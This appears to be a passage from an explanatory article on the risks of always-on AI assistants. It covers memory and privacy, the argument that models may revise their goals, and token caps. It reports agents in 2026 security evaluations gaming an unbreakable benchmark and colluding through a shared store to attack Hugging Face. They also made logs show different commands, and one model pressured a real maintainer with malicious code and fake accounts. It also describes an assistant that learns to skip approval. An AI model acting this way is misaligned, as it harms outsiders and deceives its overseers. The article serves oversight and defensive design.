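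Consent from the user doesn't cover everyone whose information the assistant reads. Suppose the colleague tells the manager, not her assistant, that he can't come at nine because of a hospital appointment. If the assistant stores the reason, it might later mention the appointment when writing to the other invitees. It only needs to save that he can't make nine.

Deleting the email may leave other copies. The table shows where its contents could be after one night.

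| Copy | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Original email | The user deletes it |
| Transcript of the run | The user or developer deletes the session |
| Note in the memory store | Someone deletes the note and any saved earlier versions |
| New store from a nightly review | Someone finds and deletes what the review took from the note |
| Provider's prompt cache | It expires, normally within five minutes or an hour of its last use |

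The provider may also keep its own logs. If the user runs the assistant at home, the files stay on their computer, but the software still sends the context to a provider unless the model also runs there.

The nightly review causes the most trouble because it can merge the colleague's appointment into a general statement, such as "often unavailable on Thursdays", that a search for "hospital" won't find. The source records that help trace planted content would also let the software find every note that came from the deleted email.

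Most of the inspection tools described earlier are for developers, and the manager can use them only if the assistant's maker builds her a screen for them. By default, OpenClaw's chat window hides what the assistant read during a heartbeat, so a user could easily think nothing had happened.

A full transcript helps the manager find out why the assistant wrote to the wrong person, but it also preserves the private mail that the assistant read. One compromise is to delete the transcripts after a few weeks and keep a shorter log of the time, tool, recipient and permission for each action. The software should write this log from the tool calls, because if the model wrote it, the manager would be relying on the assistant's account of its own work.

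### Whether idle thinking could change a model's goals

A more serious worry is that a model with memory and time to think might reach different conclusions about its goals. Seth Herd's LessWrong post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on language models. Herd imagines "SuperClaude", a very helpful agent that thinks a lot while solving complicated problems.

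Herd argues that an agent this capable will reason about its main goals as well as the steps towards them. Long chains of reasoning are likely, in Herd's view, to take the model far outside its training set, unless its makers have trained it on every hypothetical it could construct. If the model had enough memory, its conclusions about its goals would have lasting effects, and Herd considers those conclusions very hard to predict.

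SuperClaude reasons while doing assigned work, so the argument doesn't depend on idle time. Background runs would give such a model more chances to reason this way, with fewer people watching. They would also change its context, because the assistant's notes accumulate over months. The model's developers can't have tested it with those notes, because the notes didn't exist yet.

Herd's colleagues found the argument unintuitive in several ways. Herd replied in the comments that nobody had offered a mechanism that would keep such a model from thinking about its goals. Herd wrote that expecting it not to is like assuming that an employee who wants to understand things and be useful will never think beyond the task in front of them.

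Even if the employee comparison is right, thinking about a goal may not change it. Most people who wonder why they do their job still go to work the next day. *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), a post on the opposing side, asks why models would suddenly start having thoughts of taking over if they never have before. That is reasonable evidence about existing models, but weaker evidence about Herd's case, which concerns more capable models that reason for longer and remember what they concluded.

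Lasting memory is therefore one of the main points at issue. A commenter on Herd's earlier post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, points out that a language model can learn very little after release because its weights are frozen after training. The commenter expects developers to add some form of memory, because its absence may be the only thing preventing AI from replacing remote workers. The notes that always-on assistants keep are already a simple form of memory.

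These assistants give Herd's process less opportunity to occur than "always-on" suggests. A run is usually short, and the model does nothing between runs. A plan survives between runs only if the software stores it, such as in a note, a transcript or a scheduled job. People can read and delete all of these, and the user can turn the heartbeat off. None of the agents that Szeider left without a task tried to continue past the end of the session.

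These safeguards only work if somebody uses them. They would also be weaker if developers moved memory from text into fast weights, which people can't read. A harmful conclusion might also look harmless. For example, the assistant might review its records, find that the manager approved 97 of its last 100 drafts, and save the lesson that asking her first is usually unnecessary. The lesson follows from accurate records and doesn't concern the assistant's goals, but later runs might start sending messages without approval.

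This ordinary overreach is the better-documented risk for current assistants. The models in the HALO study didn't need to reconsider their goals to step in too early or go too far. Herd's argument remains plausible for more capable agents, and Herd suggests researchers can study parts of it in current ones. For example, they could give an assistant chances to act without approval, once with an empty memory and again with notes from 30, 60 and 90 days of use. If it overstepped more often as the notes accumulated, developers would have a reason to limit its memory or reset it regularly.

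### Two incidents in security tests

In July 2026, unattended agents attacked outsiders in two incidents. Both happened during evaluations in which people had assigned the agents hacking tasks and switched off some safeguards. The incidents show how hard it can be to supervise agents that work for a long time without a person watching. They can't show what background thinking leads to, because neither involved an idle assistant.

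OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

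An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's targets are impossible to break in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They wanted to fool a scorer they thought would read their transcripts, but OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did.

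The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers. An assistant with a private inbox has no such group, and the manager's meeting notes don't have a hidden score. The assistant can still be given an impossible task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone when none exists, so its developer should give it an acceptable way to report failure.

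OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. On 4 July, agents used the software store so heavily that they caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages earlier agents had left, and approved a restart on 7 July. Within about a day, the new agents had found ways to communicate through it again. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company learned of the breach a week after it happened.

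The logs were also difficult to use because most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model calls in six days, and still had to rely heavily on AI agents that made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack.

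In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the log show a different command from the one they ran. The examples investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the transcripts. Even so, software outside the agent's control should write the log of a background run.

Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had restricted the investigation to seven questions and a short period, and could redact the report. One reader also expected that the staff who handle alerts would see only model-written summaries of hundreds of agents' work, which might be too favourable to the agents. The manager would have the same problem if she relied on her assistant to summarise its own overnight work.

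Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

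In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute's security staff discovered the incident on 28 July, when they noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems (UK AISI's *Incident Report*).

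The institute then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results.

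An approval system shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of why an action is allowed. Before the assistant sends a message to the finance director, for example, the system should check for itself whether the assistant has permission. Asking the model beforehand whether it would send such a message isn't enough either, because it may not do what it said.

Problems can stay undiscovered for much longer than a week. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. One of these cases occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, but found no further cases as severe. Home users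 have far fewer transcripts to check, but they don't have a security team to check them.

### A token cap as a safety measure

A token cap limits how long an agent can work and how much it can do, which helps against harm that takes sustained effort. Wijk and colleagues link the scale of the OpenAI agents' projects to the number of agents running at once and to budgets that let some run for many days. With much smaller budgets, the agents would probably have achieved less.

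Their individual budgets didn't limit the group, however. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others. A background assistant can do something similar on its own, because one run can save a plan that the next run continues with a fresh budget. Only a daily or monthly cap limits the total number of tokens those runs can spend on the plan.

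Agents near the end of their budgets weren't reliably cautious. Some acted as "recruiters", looking for other agents with little budget left and persuading them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Because the recruiters could apply considerable pressure, this is weak evidence about how an assistant would behave alone. It is still a reason to keep the same permissions in force until the budget runs out.

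The main weakness of a spending cap is that a harmful action can cost very little. With a working cache, an assistant can forward a confidential file or delete a folder in a single request that costs less than a cent. The table applies the earlier limits of 50 cents per run and $3 a day, using illustrative costs.

| What goes wrong | Approximate cost | Effect of the caps |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps researching a hopeless question | As much as the caps allow | They stop it |
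| It sends a confidential file to the wrong person | 1 cent | None |
| It sends 40 unwanted messages in one run | 45 cents | None |
| It sends 40 unwanted messages every hour | $10.80 a day | The daily cap stops it after a few runs |

The developer can limit harmful actions more directly by capping the number of actions. For example, the software could allow three outgoing messages a night, only to people the manager has written to before, and no deletions or payments. These limits would stop most of the 40 messages, however few tokens they used. They wouldn't stop one bad message to a known colleague, so sensitive messages would still need approval.

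When a run reaches its cap, the software can also alert the manager and list the actions the assistant has taken. This would reveal a runaway job, but not a confidential file sent for a cent, because spending that little would not by itself trigger the alert.

In an emergency, revoking access is better than lowering the cap, because a lower cap may not stop a tool that is already running. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems, regardless of how much budget they had left. The manager should likewise be able to disconnect her assistant in her mail and calendar account settings, without having to ask the assistant to stop.
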